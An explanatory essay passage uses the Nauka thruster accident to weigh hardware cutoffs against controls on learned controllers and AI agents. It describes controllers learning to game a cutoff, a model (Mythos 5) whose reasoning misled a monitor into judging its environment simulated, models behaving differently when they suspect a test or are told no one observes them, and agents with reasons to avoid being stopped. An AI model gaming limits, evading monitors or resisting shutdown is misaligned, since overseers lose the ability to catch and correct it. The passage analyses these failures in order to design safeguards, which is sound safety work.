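Nauka's thrusters stopped by themselves, probably because they ran out of propellant, and the station was apparently undamaged, so the accident looked less serious than the underlying fault was. A runaway software agent is unlikely to stop by itself or to leave no damage. Somebody else supplies and pays for its computing time, so it can continue until someone notices, and if it copies private data, nobody can undo that.

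Nauka's outcome is therefore no reassurance about systems that don't run out of fuel or power. Engineers can impose a similar limit with a prepaid budget that expires unless a person renews it. Battery-powered robots are closer to Nauka because their batteries run down, but a robot arm plugged into the wall has no such limit.

Nauka is also evidence that a human operator with a working switch could have helped. That evidence is weaker for software agents, because their faults are harder to notice.

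### Controllers that adapt to the cutoff

The estimate that a one-minute limit would have held Nauka's turn to a few degrees assumes that the limit wouldn't have changed the program's behavior. That is reasonable for a fixed program, because adding a relay to the valve circuit doesn't change its code. But training a learned controller with the relay in place can change how it behaves. Without anything resembling intent, it could learn to fire for 59 seconds, pause and fire again if that earned a better score and nothing limited the total firing time.

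Experiments confirm that controllers adapt to protection during training. Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers depended on a safety layer more often when they were trained on actions chosen by their current version than when they were trained on actions from a separate source. Engineers therefore cannot estimate a cutoff's value by assuming that the learned controller would be the same with or without it.

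A controller that produces language can also influence a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the fact. They caught two of three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The company found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the incidents, so misleading the monitor did not require a plan to deceive. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

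Those tests are weaker evidence than the same tests would be for a thruster. A model may act differently if it suspects a test, whereas Nauka's valves would have behaved the same on a test stand as in orbit. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

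In the cost rule, the share of runaways that the cutoff catches is then no longer fixed. If a monitor catches 90 percent in testing but only 10 percent once the controller has learned how the monitor behaves, the tolerable false-trip rate in the first example drops from 9 to 1 per 1,000 hours. The incentives in the off-switch game also apply here, since an agent confident in its own judgement may have a reason to avoid being stopped. Nauka provides no evidence on any of this, because its program could not learn about a cutoff or act on what it learned.

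Littlewood and Rushby's argument applies to adaptive controllers better than ordinary failure rates do. A monitor that misses one random demand in 1,000 could miss every demand that an adaptive controller steers towards the monitor's weak spot. A device with no design flaw has no such weak spot, however the controller acts. The cutoff's simplicity is therefore more valuable for adaptive controllers than it was for Nauka. The device still protects only against the hazard it measures, and only while the controller cannot bypass it, change its settings or persuade a person to switch it off.
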